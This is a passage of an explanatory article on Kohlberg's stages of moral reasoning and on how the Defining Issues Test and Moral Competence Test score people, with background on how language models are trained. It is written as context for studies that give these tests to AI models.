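# Kohlberg's stages of moral development applied to language models

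## Kohlberg's theory of moral stages

Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987) was an American psychologist who argued that people's moral reasoning develops through six stages, always in the same order. Psychologists still use questionnaires that grew out of his theory. Since 2023 researchers have also given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have reported that recent models score as high as graduate students or higher. This use is odd because psychologists designed the questionnaires for people, to track how they develop morally as they grow up. What a model's score could mean depends first on what Kohlberg claimed about people and how well he supported it.

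### From Piaget to the Heinz dilemma

Kohlberg presented the first version of his theory in his 1958 doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago. He modelled it on the work of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children's thinking changes with age. Piaget held that organised mental structures govern a child's thoughts and actions, and that these structures change in an ordered sequence as the child deals with the world (Snarey and Samuelson, 2014).

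Piaget found only two broad phases in moral judgment. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, gives the best-known example, in which one boy breaks fifteen cups while trying to help his mother and another breaks one cup while trying to steal cookies. Young children tend to think the first boy did worse because he did more damage. Children from about ten or eleven judge the boys by their intentions. Piaget's account of moral judgment more or less stopped there, although he thought reasoning in general kept developing until at least sixteen. Kohlberg suspected that moral reasoning also kept developing, and he interviewed 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16.

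Kohlberg's method became the Moral Judgment Interview, in which the interviewer tells a story where two moral claims conflict. In the most famous story, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what he paid for the radium in it. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about half the price, and the druggist refuses to lower it or let him pay the rest later. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. The interviewer then asks whether he should have done that.

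The score depends on the subject's reasons, not on whether they say Heinz should steal the drug. The interviewer draws out those reasons with further questions, such as whether Heinz had a right to the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him. Trained scorers then assign a stage to the reasons. Kohlberg had other scorers rate a sample of the interviews independently and found high agreement between them.

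*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* points out that Kohlberg worked from the justifications people could put into words, not from patterns in their judgments. A child who judges sensibly but explains badly therefore scores at a low stage. Later work on young children, including infants who cannot yet speak, suggests that a good deal of moral sense develops before children can express it. The Defining Issues Test, a simpler questionnaire by the psychologist James Rest, asks people to rate and rank ready-made considerations instead of explaining their judgments.

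### The six stages

Kohlberg grouped the stages into three levels. At the preconventional level (Stages 1 and 2), people treat morality as something external, a matter of punishment or personal advantage. At the conventional level (Stages 3 and 4), they reason as members of a family or society. At the postconventional level (Stages 5 and 6), they ask what any society ought to protect and judge their own society by the answer.

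Each stage can support either verdict on Heinz. The reasons in the table paraphrase Crain's examples and explanations, except for those marked with an asterisk, which fit the stage's definition but do not appear in Crain's account.

| Stage | A reason to steal | A reason not to steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | He asked first and took nothing big, so nobody will punish him. | It is against the law, and he will get punished. |
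| 2. Individual interest and exchange | He may need his wife at home to look after the children. | He might get more years in prison than he could bear. |
| 3. Good relationships | No husband should sit back and watch his wife die. | A decent man does not steal, and his family would be ashamed of him.* |
| 4. Social order | A husband has a duty that society relies on; he should steal and then accept his sentence.* | If everyone broke the law for a good reason, there would be chaos. |
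| 5. Social contract and rights | Her right to live outranks the druggist's property. | Laws are agreements, and he should work to change a bad one by democratic means.* |
| 6. Universal principles | Someone who did not know whether he would be Heinz, the druggist or the wife would put life before property. | Other patients may need the same dose, and their lives count as much as hers.* |

People at different stages can use the same words. Children at Stage 1 and adults at Stage 4 both object that theft is illegal, but the child can add only that thieves go to jail, while the adult can explain what laws do for a society. The phrase "right to life" appears at both Stage 4 and Stage 5. At Stage 4 the speaker accepts the right because their group or religion does, and would presumably give it up if the group valued property more. At Stage 5 the speaker tries to work out why any society should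 honour it. Kohlberg therefore told scorers not to award Stage 5 for vocabulary but to identify the reasoning behind it, which is hard to do from a transcript alone.

The separation of reasoning from verdict weakens at Stage 6, where the form of the reasoning is supposed to determine the answer. Kohlberg based this stage largely on the work of the philosophers Immanuel Kant and John Rawls. According to *The Moral Development of the Child*, its principles of justice had to be consistent, universalizable (fit to apply to everyone) and reversible (still acceptable after the parties trade places). Rawls tried to secure this with the "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Kohlberg thought that all three parties to the Heinz story, reasoning this way, would agree that the wife must be saved. So a person can argue against the theft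 in Stage 6 terms, but by Kohlberg's own account of the case, he has probably argued badly.

### What makes them stages

Kohlberg claimed that his six kinds of moral reasoning were more than a useful classification. He adopted Piaget's criteria for a true stage, which require the kinds of thinking to differ in quality, as obeying an authority differs from striking a bargain, and not just in amount. He also held that the stages come in the same order in every culture, a claim that a large literature has since addressed. The remaining criteria matter most for inferring a stage from a test.

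In Kohlberg's theory, children move through the stages in a fixed order, starting at Stage 1, without skipping any or going back. A person may stop at any stage, and many adults never reach Stage 5.

Kohlberg's stages are meant to be **structured wholes**, general ways of thinking that appear across problems with little in common. Asked why anyone should keep a promise, a child at Stage 2 talks about needing the other person's help some day, which is the same logic of exchange that he applies to Heinz. The evidence for this consistency is moderate. Kohlberg's team found that people reasoned at their dominant stage about two-thirds of the time across nine dilemmas. Crain calls this a fair degree of consistency, allowing for people who are between stages, though a third of a person's reasoning is a lot to attribute to transition. Critics consider the spread a problem. The Internet Encyclopedia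 of Philosophy's *Moral Development* reports that a majority of subjects score at two adjacent stages, and sometimes three, on a scale that in practice has five.

Under **hierarchic integration**, each stage keeps the insights of the one before but treats them as only part of a wider view. Someone at Stage 4 can see that Heinz meant to do good, which is all that matters at Stage 3, but also considers what would happen if good intentions excused every theft. If this is right, people should understand the stages below their own and find them inadequate. Rest tested this prediction by showing adolescents arguments from different stages. They understood the lower-stage arguments but disliked them, and preferred the highest-stage arguments they were shown, whether or not they fully understood them.

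That last detail supports Kohlberg's theory, since it suggests that people sense the merit of an argument before they can make it themselves. It also means liking a Stage 5 argument is weaker evidence of Stage 5 reasoning than producing one.

### How people move from one stage to the next

Kohlberg thought that people build each stage themselves because the old one stops working. He denied that the stages unfold from a genetic plan or that adults teach them. Crain adds that it is hard to imagine parents and teachers systematically teaching each new way of thinking in the right order.

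Crain imagines a man who says that everyone must obey a new law because laws hold society together. A woman replies that Nazi Germany was well organised too. The man cannot accept what his principle now implies. He can ignore the case or modify the principle, but if he meets enough such cases, he may start asking what makes a social order worth keeping, which is a Stage 5 question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes a general process in which people first force awkward cases into their existing way of thinking, then make ad hoc exceptions, and finally reorganise their thinking to account for those exceptions. Seeing a dispute from other people's points of view helps, because this is how people most often encounter claims that their own reasoning left out.

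Classroom experiments give this account some support. Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt ran twelve weekly discussions with sixth-graders, in which he posed dilemmas, let the children argue, and encouraged arguments one stage above those of most of the class. More than half moved up a full stage. Later attempts produced smaller gains, usually a third of a stage or less, though still more than in comparison groups without the discussions. These smaller gains are a reason not to rely on Blatt's first result. When Elliot Turiel had children only listen to adults' moral judgments, their reasoning changed only slightly, which fits Kohlberg's view that children must reorganise their own thinking.

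### Is later better?

The phrase "moral development" combines a psychological claim, that people's reasoning changes in a certain order, with a philosophical claim, that each change is an improvement. Either could be true without the other. For instance, people's reasoning might predictably get worse as they learned to rationalise.

In *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg argued that moral education needs an idea of development with both a philosophical and a psychological justification. Without such an idea, the teacher either imposes a set of values or treats all values as equally good. He argued that a later stage is more adequate, by a standard that both sides should accept, because it handles problems that the earlier one could not and gives up nothing of value. He also measured progress by criteria drawn from Kant, which irritated philosophers who disagreed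 with Kant and did not think that interviews with Chicago schoolboys could settle the matter.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to these critics that Kohlberg's theory can do without most of its philosophy. The observed sequence of stages doesn't depend on the claim that justice is the core of morality, and a version of utilitarianism that gives weight to rights would probably rank the stages in much the same way. That seems right as a defence of the data, but it leaves less support for calling the later stages "higher".

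People do at least perceive the ranking. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort typical statements from the different stages by moral sophistication, and their ordering supported the hypothesised hierarchy. The study measured how sophisticated the statements seemed, so it doesn't show that higher-stage arguments are more likely to be right.

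The philosophical claim could apply to a chatbot's answer as readily as to a student's, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who or what produced it. The psychological claim is about a history of development, so it could apply to a language model only if the model had a history of the relevant kind.

### The twenty-year study

To test whether individuals move through the stages in order, researchers have to follow the same people over time, because interviews with children of different ages can only show that older groups score higher. In two early studies, researchers retested teenagers every three years. Most stayed at the same stage or rose by one, but contrary to the theory, some seemed to have skipped a stage and others had gone backwards.

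Kohlberg responded by changing the scoring. He had come to think that his first manual gave too much weight to what people concluded and too little to how they reasoned. He and his colleagues wrote a stricter manual using interviews with seven boys from the original sample, then applied it to 51 others. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and their colleagues published the results in *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983), which covers 58 boys retested every three or four years over twenty years.

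Under the new scoring manual, no participant skipped a stage, and according to Crain, about 6 percent showed signs of regression. Four other longitudinal studies from the period had similar results, although two found regression of up to 15 percent.

The team tested the manual on boys other than the seven they had used to write it, which guards against the crudest kind of fitting. But they revised the scoring after finding the anomalies, and a manual that makes high stages harder to reach may remove some regressions only by removing the early high scores from which people could fall. The study would also miss any reversal that began and ended between interviews. The fixed order seems well supported as a description of how these boys' interviews scored over time, but somewhat less so as a general psychological law. The sample was also entirely male, which the psychologist Carol Gilligan and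 others later raised in their criticism. Sources disagree about the boys' social backgrounds. Crain describes middle- and lower-class families, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a private boys' school.

The stricter scoring lowered everyone's scores. Stage 4 had been dominant by age sixteen under the old manual, but under the new one it became dominant only when the men were in their twenties and thirties. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph of the 1983 data, shows Stages 1 and 2 falling sharply in early adolescence, Stage 3 rising and then declining, and Stage 4 climbing throughout. According to Crain, Stage 5 first appeared in the mid-twenties and never became common. He writes that most urban middle-class American adults reach Stage 4 and a small percentage use some Stage 5 reasoning. A language model whose answers met the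 interview's standard for Stage 5 would therefore score higher than most of the men in the study.

Under the new manual, scorers counted all postconventional answers as Stage 5, and Stage 6 remained only as a "theoretical stage". Kohlberg and other researchers had failed to find people who consistently reasoned at Stage 6, and he had concluded that his dilemmas could not separate it from Stage 5. Crain (1985) describes the change as temporary, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kohlberg's research programme eventually withdrew the Stage 6 finding because it lacked reliable data. Reports that a language model reasons at Stage 6 therefore use a category that Kohlberg's scorers had stopped assigning to people.

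### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Developers set those numbers in two main phases.

The first is text prediction. The training program takes a passage from an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the word that actually follows would have been more likely. After a huge number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a child's excuse or a philosopher's argument about rights. It doesn't have to master the child's reasoning before it trains on the philosopher's. The collection may well include the Heinz dilemma and sample answers sorted by stage, since textbook accounts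 of Kohlberg are freely available online.

After this phase, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. The second phase, alignment training, teaches it to do so. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers and train it to produce similar ones. They also have people compare pairs of answers and say which is more helpful, less harmful or more principled, and then train the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. Some developers write a set of principles and have another model do much of the comparing. Alignment training shapes a model's answers mainly through outside approval, whereas Kohlberg thought that outside approval and instruction could do little to create a new stage in a child.

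The trained model usually picks each word partly at random, according to probabilities it computes, so it can give different answers to the same dilemma. The wording of the question and any instructions before it also change these probabilities. A single reply to the Heinz dilemma is therefore one of several the model could have given, and some of the others might have been scored at a different stage.

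## How the tests turn answers into scores

Kohlberg's interview requires trained scorers, but Rest's Defining Issues Test (DIT) and the Moral Competence Test (MCT), by the German psychologist Georg Lind, are scored by arithmetic. In both tests, respondents judge ready-made reasons. The DIT score depends on which considerations they rank highest, and the MCT score depends on whether they rate arguments by their moral quality or by the side they support.

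Kohlberg had doubts about the DIT from the beginning. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) recall in *Alchemy and Beyond* that he compared it to alchemy, because measuring moral development from simple ratings and rankings seemed too good to be true.

### One dilemma from start to finish

The original DIT, which Rest published in 1974, has six dilemmas, including Heinz and the drug, and the revised version, the DIT-2, has five. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) prints one of the five in full. In that dilemma, Mustaq Singh's family is close to starving during a famine in northern India. A rich man in the village is hoarding food to sell later at a huge profit, and Singh thinks about stealing a little from his warehouse.

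The respondent first gives a verdict on a seven-point scale, from strongly favouring the theft to strongly disfavouring it. They then rate twelve considerations from 1 (great importance) to 5 (no importance) and rank the four most important.

The considerations are short questions. One is whether the community's laws should be upheld, which looks like Stage 4. Another is whether it is only natural for a loving father to steal for his family, which looks like Stage 3. Two others look postconventional, one about the values that social cooperation will be based on and the other about laws that get in the way of a person's most basic claims. These labels are informed guesses, since the published sample doesn't include the scoring key, which respondents don't see either.

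Rest's group deliberately kept the items short and cryptic. Each item suggests a line of thinking without making the case for a verdict, so the respondent has to supply the rest. Someone who can't do that should find the item pointless and pass over it. The DIT depends heavily on this assumption because the form has no space for respondents to explain how they understood an item.

As in Kohlberg's interview, the verdict has no effect on the main score.

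### The P-score

An item earns 4 points if the respondent ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. The P-score counts only the points that go to Stage 5 and Stage 6 items. Each dilemma has 10 points to give out, so multiplying by ten puts the result on a scale up to 100:

P = 10 × (4a₁ + 3a₂ + 2a₃ + 1a₄)

Here a₁ is 1 if the top-ranked item belongs to Stage 5 or 6 and 0 if it doesn't, and a₂, a₃ and a₄ are defined the same way for the other ranks. The test score is the average over the dilemmas.

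Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, give an example in which the four ranked items come from Stages 5, 4, 6 and 3. They use the same weights to score the lower stages, which Rest's group combined into two further categories.

| Rank | Stage of the item | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 40 | Postconventional |
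| Second | 4 | 30 | Maintaining norms |
| Third | 6 | 20 | Postconventional |
| Fourth | 3 | 10 | Personal interests |

This respondent has a P-score of 60, a maintaining-norms score of 30 and a personal-interests score of 10. If they had swapped their top two items, the P-score would have been 50. The three scores don't always add up to 100, because a few items are nonsense or hostile to society's institutions and count towards none of them.

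The highest possible score depends on how many postconventional items a dilemma contains. A respondent can score 100 on a dilemma with four by giving them all four ranks, but at most 90 on a dilemma with three, because the fourth rank has to go to another kind of item. Rest, Thoma and colleagues give the range of the six-dilemma test as 0 to 95, which would be correct if half the dilemmas have three such items and half have four.

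A respondent who ranked items at random would still score above zero. If k of the twelve items are postconventional, each rank has a k in 12 chance of going to one of them, so the expected score is 10 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × k/12, or 100k/12. That comes to 25 when k is 3 and 33.3 when k is 4. On a six-dilemma test with three dilemmas of each kind, random respondents would average about 29, and roughly two-thirds of them would score between 20 and 38. Khandelwal and colleagues use a baseline of this kind, in which a model picks its top four at random from the twelve statements.

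### From stages to schemas

Although the test came out of a stage theory, a P-score of 37 or 54 doesn't place anyone at a stage. Rest's group argued that people use several kinds of reasoning at the same time, so they asked how much a person uses each kind and under what conditions. In their view, a person develops by using the higher kinds more and the lower kinds less. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) contrasts these shifting proportions with Kohlberg's staircase, which people climb one step at a time.

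They also replaced the word "stage" with "schema", a term from cognitive psychology. A schema is a general knowledge structure in long-term memory. People form schemas by noticing what recurs in their experience and use them to interpret new situations and fill in missing information. A DIT item is meant to activate a moral schema if the respondent has one that fits.

There are three moral schemas, which Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, describe in detail:

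- **Personal interests** combines Stages 2 and 3. People using it consider what each person in the dilemma stands to gain or lose, including those they are fond of, without asking how a whole society could cooperate. Rest's group merged the two stages because responses to their items clustered together as a single factor.
- **Maintaining norms** comes from Stage 4. Strangers need clear rules that apply to everyone, and authorities whom people obey out of respect for the system. That a law or an established role requires something is reason enough to do it.
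- **Postconventional** combines Stages 5 and 6. Moral obligations should rest on ideals that people can share, bind everyone reciprocally and stay open to criticism.

The postconventional schema is broader than Kohlberg's top stages, which drew heavily on Rawls. Someone who reasons in terms of utility, virtues or a social contract can qualify, but someone who holds that God's will is beyond scrutiny can't. A high P-score therefore doesn't show which moral theory a respondent favours, or whether they have one.

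Rest's group also dropped Kohlberg's claim that his stages were universal, and left it to research to find out how similar moral thinking is across cultures. They limited the theory mostly to macromorality, their term for questions about laws, institutions and cooperation among strangers. They said less about micromorality, which covers face-to-face relationships with family, friends and colleagues.

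Rest and colleagues disagreed most with Kohlberg about his reliance on what people can put into words. They objected that people know much more than they can explain, just as a three-year-old follows grammatical rules they can't state. They also noticed that interview subjects tended to echo the psychologist's own theory. For example, Kohlberg's subjects talked like Rawls, and those of his critic Carol Gilligan talked like feminists.

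Recognising an argument is easier than producing one, so postconventional thinking is much more common on the DIT than in Kohlberg's interviews. Rest's group saw this as a strength, because the test gives people credit for what they know but can't say. It could also mean that the DIT applies a lower standard. Either way, a P-score of 50 is not equivalent to a Stage 5 result in an interview.

### Checks for careless answers

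Some people fill in a questionnaire without reading it. Rest's group received answer sheets on which respondents had coloured in the bubbles to draw Christmas trees. The group designed checks for four problems and discards the whole form if a respondent fails any of them.

The check for random answers compares the ratings with the rankings. If someone ranks an item first but has rated two other items as more important, each of those two contradictions counts 4 points. Contradictions involving the second, third and fourth ranks count 3, 2 and 1. The total across the DIT-2's five dilemmas can reach 600, and the limit is 200. A researcher who collects only the rankings can't run this check.

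Another check is for respondents who choose items because they sound impressive. The famine dilemma includes the question "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?", which means nothing. Nonsense items like this earn the usual 4, 3, 2 or 1 points when a respondent ranks them, and a total above 10 disqualifies the form, so a respondent can rank nonsense first in two dilemmas but not in three. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development at the University of Alabama, which distributes and scores the test, says in *About the DIT* that the check is meant to detect people trying to fake a high score.

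A form also fails if too many answers are missing, or if the respondent gives the same rating to at least eleven of the twelve items in two or more dilemmas.

The group set these limits by trial and error. They made up fake forms from random numbers and drawings, then looked for limits that would catch them all while accepting most real ones. When they tested the new rules on 200 people, they discarded 8 forms. The old rules would have removed 46, including more than half of those from ninth-graders (aged about 14 or 15).

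### The DIT-2 and the N2 score

By the 1990s, parts of the original test were badly dated, including a dilemma that presented the Vietnam War as a current event. The DIT-2 has new stories and wording, but each of its five dilemmas corresponds to one in the original test. For example, a story about a famine replaces the Heinz dilemma.

Along with the new dilemmas came a new score. The P-score ignores all the ratings and everything about the lower-stage items beyond the fact that they took up a rank. When Rest's group looked again at the results of an ethics course for dental students, they found that the students had changed in two ways. They gave more weight to postconventional items, and they also became more dismissive of simplistic ones. Lind had noticed in the 1970s that the gap between people's ratings of high-stage and low-stage items widens with education. The N2 score adds this gap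 to P:

N2 = P + 3 × (average rating of Stage 5–6 items − average rating of Stage 2–3 items) ÷ standard deviation of those ratings

The numbers on the printed form must be reversed for this calculation, so that a higher rating means greater importance. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are, adjusts for people who use more or less of the scale. The group multiplied by three because the gap varied about a third as much between people as P did. They then rescaled N2 to have the same average and spread as P in a reference sample of 1,115 people.

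Two respondents with a P-score of 60 can therefore get different N2 scores. If one rates the personal-interest items almost as highly as the postconventional ones and the other rates them much lower, the second gets the higher N2 score. Ratings of the Stage 4 items, which concern law and order, don't affect this part of the calculation.

Rest and colleagues tried dozens of formulas before settling on N2. They kept it because it generally showed the trends they expected more strongly, such as higher scores among people with more education. Those trends are therefore weaker evidence for N2 than they would be if the group had chosen the formula before checking for them. The new scoring also mattered more than the new dilemmas. When the group applied it to the old test, that test did about as well as the DIT-2.

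The Center also sorts respondents into seven profile types. Respondents in the "consolidated" types (1, 4 and 7) clearly prefer one schema, while those in the "transitional" types (2, 3, 5 and 6) don't distinguish much between items from different schemas. The types bring back something like a stage label. But a person can move from a consolidated type to a transitional type as they develop, so a less clear-cut profile can be a sign of progress.

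A shorter version, the behavioural DIT or bDIT, is for behavioural experiments and brain-imaging studies. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the Center warns against using it in studies that are mainly about moral development, partly because it provides no N2 score. The same page offers a manual for calculating the original test's P-score by hand, but calculating N2 by hand would take several hours per person. For the DIT-2, the Center scores only the online version with all five dilemmas, according to its *DIT-2 Scoring Requirements*.

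### What people score

A common rule of thumb for the P-score puts school pupils at about 20 to 30, college students and average adults at 40 to 46, and graduate students at 53 to 63. The study that introduced the DIT-2 only partly supports this. The same 200 people took both versions of the test, with these average scores after the reliability checks:

| Education | P-score, original DIT | N2 score, DIT-2 |
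|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| College freshmen | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| College seniors | 33.7 | 40.4 |
| Graduate or professional school | 53.9 | 53.3 |

The top and bottom groups fit the rule of thumb, but the college students' P-scores are well below it. The sample may explain this, since the average for college students seems to depend a lot on the college. The freshmen and seniors came from one university in the south-eastern United States, and Rest and colleagues describe their participants as more conservative than the 62 students in an earlier study, who averaged 48.6.

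The graduate group was also unusual, since 37 of its 53 members were finishing a degree in dentistry, 13 attended a seminary and only 3 were doctoral students in moral philosophy. Scores varied widely within each group. The standard deviation of P was about 14 for the seniors and 13 for the graduate students, so a score of 45 would be unremarkable in either.

The ninth-graders' average of 23 is lower than random ranking would produce, and the freshmen's average is close to the chance level. A person who strongly prefers Stage 3 and 4 items will score below chance, because those items take up ranks that random ranking would sometimes give to postconventional ones. These averages therefore don't mean that the students answered at random. But a respondent who understood nothing could outscore the average ninth-grader on P, which is why the reliability checks matter.

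*Moral reasoning development* (Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, 2023) provides newer norms from a much larger group of 73,740 people who took the DIT-2 between 2011 and 2020. Scores generally rose with education, though not consistently. Women had higher postconventional and N2 scores than men at every level of education.

### The Moral Competence Test

Lind's test instead measures moral competence, which he defines as the ability to solve problems and conflicts through deliberation and discussion alone, without violence, deceit or submission to an authority. Someone with this ability should be able to recognise a good argument for the other side.

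Zielina, Škoda and colleagues (2024) gave the current version to Czech medical students and describe it in *Exploring moral competence regression*. It has two dilemmas, one about workers and one about a doctor. After each dilemma, respondents rate six arguments in favour of the main character's decision and six against it. Each set has one argument for each of Kohlberg's stages.

The C-score is the percentage of the variation in a person's 24 ratings that the stage of the arguments explains:

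C = 100 × variation due to stage ÷ total variation

The scorer calculates the total variation by subtracting the person's average rating from each rating, squaring the differences and adding them up. To get the variation due to stage, the scorer first replaces each rating with the person's average for that stage, then does the same calculation. A miniature test with four arguments, rated from −4 (reject) to +4 (accept), shows how this works.

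| Argument | Follows stage only | Follows verdict only | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2, for | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Stage 2, against | −3 | −3 | −4 |
| Stage 5, for | +3 | +3 | +4 |
| Stage 5, against | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| C-score | 100 | 0 | 50 |

In all three cases the average rating is 0. The first respondent's squared ratings add up to 36. The stage averages are −3 and +3, and replacing each rating with its stage average leaves the total at 36, so C is 100 × 36/36, or 100. The second respondent's total is also 36, but each stage has a +3 and a −3, which average to 0. Stage therefore explains none of the variation, and C is 0. The third respondent prefers better arguments but also rates arguments for their own side higher. The total is 32, and the stage averages of −2 and +2 account for 16 of it, so C is 50.

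The formula doesn't measure whether someone prefers higher or lower stages, so a person who consistently accepted the Stage 2 arguments and rejected the Stage 5 ones would also get 100. The test also pools its two dilemmas, so a person who preferred Stage 5 arguments about the doctor and Stage 2 arguments about the workers could score 100 on each story separately and 0 overall. The Czech students likewise scored higher on the individual dilemmas than on the whole test.

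Random ratings also produce a C-score above zero, about 22 on average. A person's 24 ratings vary around their own average, so they can differ in 23 independent ways, and differences between the six stage averages account for 5 of these. Random ratings spread their variation evenly over all 23 on average, which gives an expected score of 100 × 5/23. The Czech students averaged 26.6, and those in their fifth year averaged 21.9. As with the ninth-graders' P-scores, an average near chance doesn't show that people answered randomly, because rating arguments by stage raises C and can offset the drop from rating them by verdict.

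### High on one test, low on the other

A respondent can score very high on one of these tests and very low on the other. Suppose a campaigner has thought hard about rights and social contracts but hates to concede a point. On the DIT, she ranks the postconventional considerations first every time and gets the maximum P-score. Few of those items take a side, so she can do this without accepting an opponent's argument. On the MCT, she accepts every argument for her own verdict and rejects every argument against it, so her C-score is 0.

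Her opposite might be a judge who cares only about upholding the law. He accepts the Stage 4 arguments on both sides of each MCT dilemma and rejects all the others equally. Stage explains all the variation in his ratings, so his C-score is 100. On the DIT he gives as many of his top ranks as he can to considerations about law and order, so his P-score is close to 0.

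## What the tests measure in people

Psychologists have disagreed about the DIT's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure, for about as long as the test has existed. Nobody can observe moral development directly and compare it with a score, so Rest and colleagues relied on indirect evidence. They listed seven things that a good measure of moral judgment should do, and cited more than 400 published articles on whether the DIT does them. Critics have mostly accepted the findings but attributed them to something other than moral development, such as political views or verbal ability.

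### The case for the DIT

The table is the group's own summary of its evidence. Gains are in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing studies that used different scales.

| What a good measure should do | What the group reports for the DIT |
|---|---|
| Separate people with more education from people with less | Education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in scores, in samples from junior high school to PhD level |
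| Show gains in people over time | A gain of 0.80 between the first and last years of college, in a dozen studies with 755 students |
| Go together with moral understanding | Correlations in the .60s with tests of how well people comprehend moral arguments |
| Respond to moral education | A gain of 0.41 for people who discussed dilemmas and 0.09 for comparison groups, in a review of more than 50 studies |
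| Go together with good conduct | Significant links with 32 of 47 measures of behaviour |
| Predict political views | Correlations of about .40 to .65 with political attitudes |
| Give consistent results | Reliability in the upper .70s to low .80s, where 1 would be perfect |

Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. Education explains a lot of the variation partly because the samples range from young teenagers to people with doctorates. It would explain less in a narrower group, such as college graduates. The college gain is roughly 11 points on the P-score, but the gap between freshmen and seniors was less than half that in the study that introduced the DIT-2.

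The teaching result is more persuasive because it includes comparison groups, which rule out age alone as the reason students improved. But a course of dilemma discussions resembles the test. Students may learn to reason better, or they may learn what kinds of considerations their teachers think are important, and either would raise their scores.

Rest and colleagues also found that people whose test answers clearly favored one schema made moral decisions more easily and answered more consistently than people who mixed all three. The measures included how often respondents said they couldn't decide what the character should do, and how much their scores varied from one dilemma to the next. The group argued that if the schemas were arbitrary groupings of items, the results would have shown no clear pattern. The findings suggest that the schemas correspond to something in people's thinking,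 but a settled political outlook could also make a person decisive and consistent.

### Politics

Rest's group listed the test's correlations with political attitudes as evidence for the test, but the psychologists Emler, Renwick and Malone took them as evidence that it measures politics. In *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation* (1983), they argued that adults who prefer Stage 4 considerations to postconventional ones are more conservative, not less developed. "Moral reasoning and political attitudes are by and large one and the same thing," they wrote. *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* (Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999) quotes this claim and disputes it.

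Emler's group had university students take the DIT twice, once as themselves and once as they thought a radical or a conservative would answer. Right-wing and moderate students got higher P-scores answering as a radical than answering as themselves.

People can clearly pretend to reason worse than they do, but the rise in scores is a problem for Kohlberg's theory, because someone who hasn't yet developed postconventional reasoning shouldn't be able to produce it on request. A student can't raise their mathematics score by pretending to be a mathematician. Emler's group concluded that the conservative students had already understood the postconventional items and had ranked them low because they disagreed with them. In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, Markoulis (1989) tried a similar experiment on 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture,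 and also sided with Emler's group.

A study of younger people found the opposite. In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau asked Chinese junior high school students to answer as someone with high principles of justice would, and they couldn't raise their scores. The instructions were different, but age may matter more. University students have probably heard enough radicals to guess what one would say, whereas a thirteen-year-old may not know which items to pick. If so, a low score usually means that a child doesn't understand the higher-scoring answers, but an educated adult with a low score could just as well disagree with them.

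Emler and two other colleagues returned to the argument in 1998. Thoma and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, replied that the research clearly shows that scores change when people approach the test differently, but provides no direct evidence about validity. They are right that a test can be informative when people answer honestly, even if they could fake it. But their reply doesn't explain why scores rose. If conservative students can recognise the postconventional items, their ordinary scores understate what they know.

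Rest's group had a better argument, that development and ideology are different but often go together, as height and weight do. As people come to think that authorities must justify themselves, they tend to find liberal positions more appealing. But there are conventional and postconventional thinkers on both the left and the right. Rest and colleagues describe the "political correctness" of the 1980s as conventional left-wing thinking and count the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick as postconventional.

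Narvaez and colleagues tested whether the P-score still predicts people's opinions once their politics and religion are known. They compared two churches of about the same size in the same neighbourhood of Minneapolis–St Paul, one liberal (United Church of Christ) and one conservative (Baptist). The 96 members in the analysis took the DIT, rated themselves from liberal to conservative, answered questions about how literally they took Christian teachings, and gave their opinions on civil liberties, including free speech, abortion and gay rights. The liberal congregation averaged 41.7 on the P-score and the conservative one 32.4, even though the Baptists had more education.

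The P-score correlated with support for civil liberties at .65, compared with .52 for which church a person belonged to. Together, the P-score, political identity and religious fundamentalism accounted for 62 percent of the variation in opinions, and each accounted for some that the other two didn't. When the researchers applied the same formula to 62 university students, it accounted for 59 percent.

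This is good evidence that the P-score adds information beyond whether someone calls themselves liberal, but weaker evidence that the added information is about moral development. The study measured political identity with a single five-point question, which captures little of a person's politics, so the P-score may have picked up political differences that the question missed. The opinions it predicted were also political. The 30 controversial items on the opinion questionnaire were chosen because they best separated a group known for defending civil liberties from a group that defended them selectively. Among the students, self-described politics predicted these opinions roughly twice as strongly as the P-score did.

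In the table, though, people who understand moral arguments better also tend to score higher, which is hard to explain if the score reflects only their politics. Among educated adults, a P-score probably reflects both what they understand and what they agree with, and the test can't separate the two.

### Verbal ability

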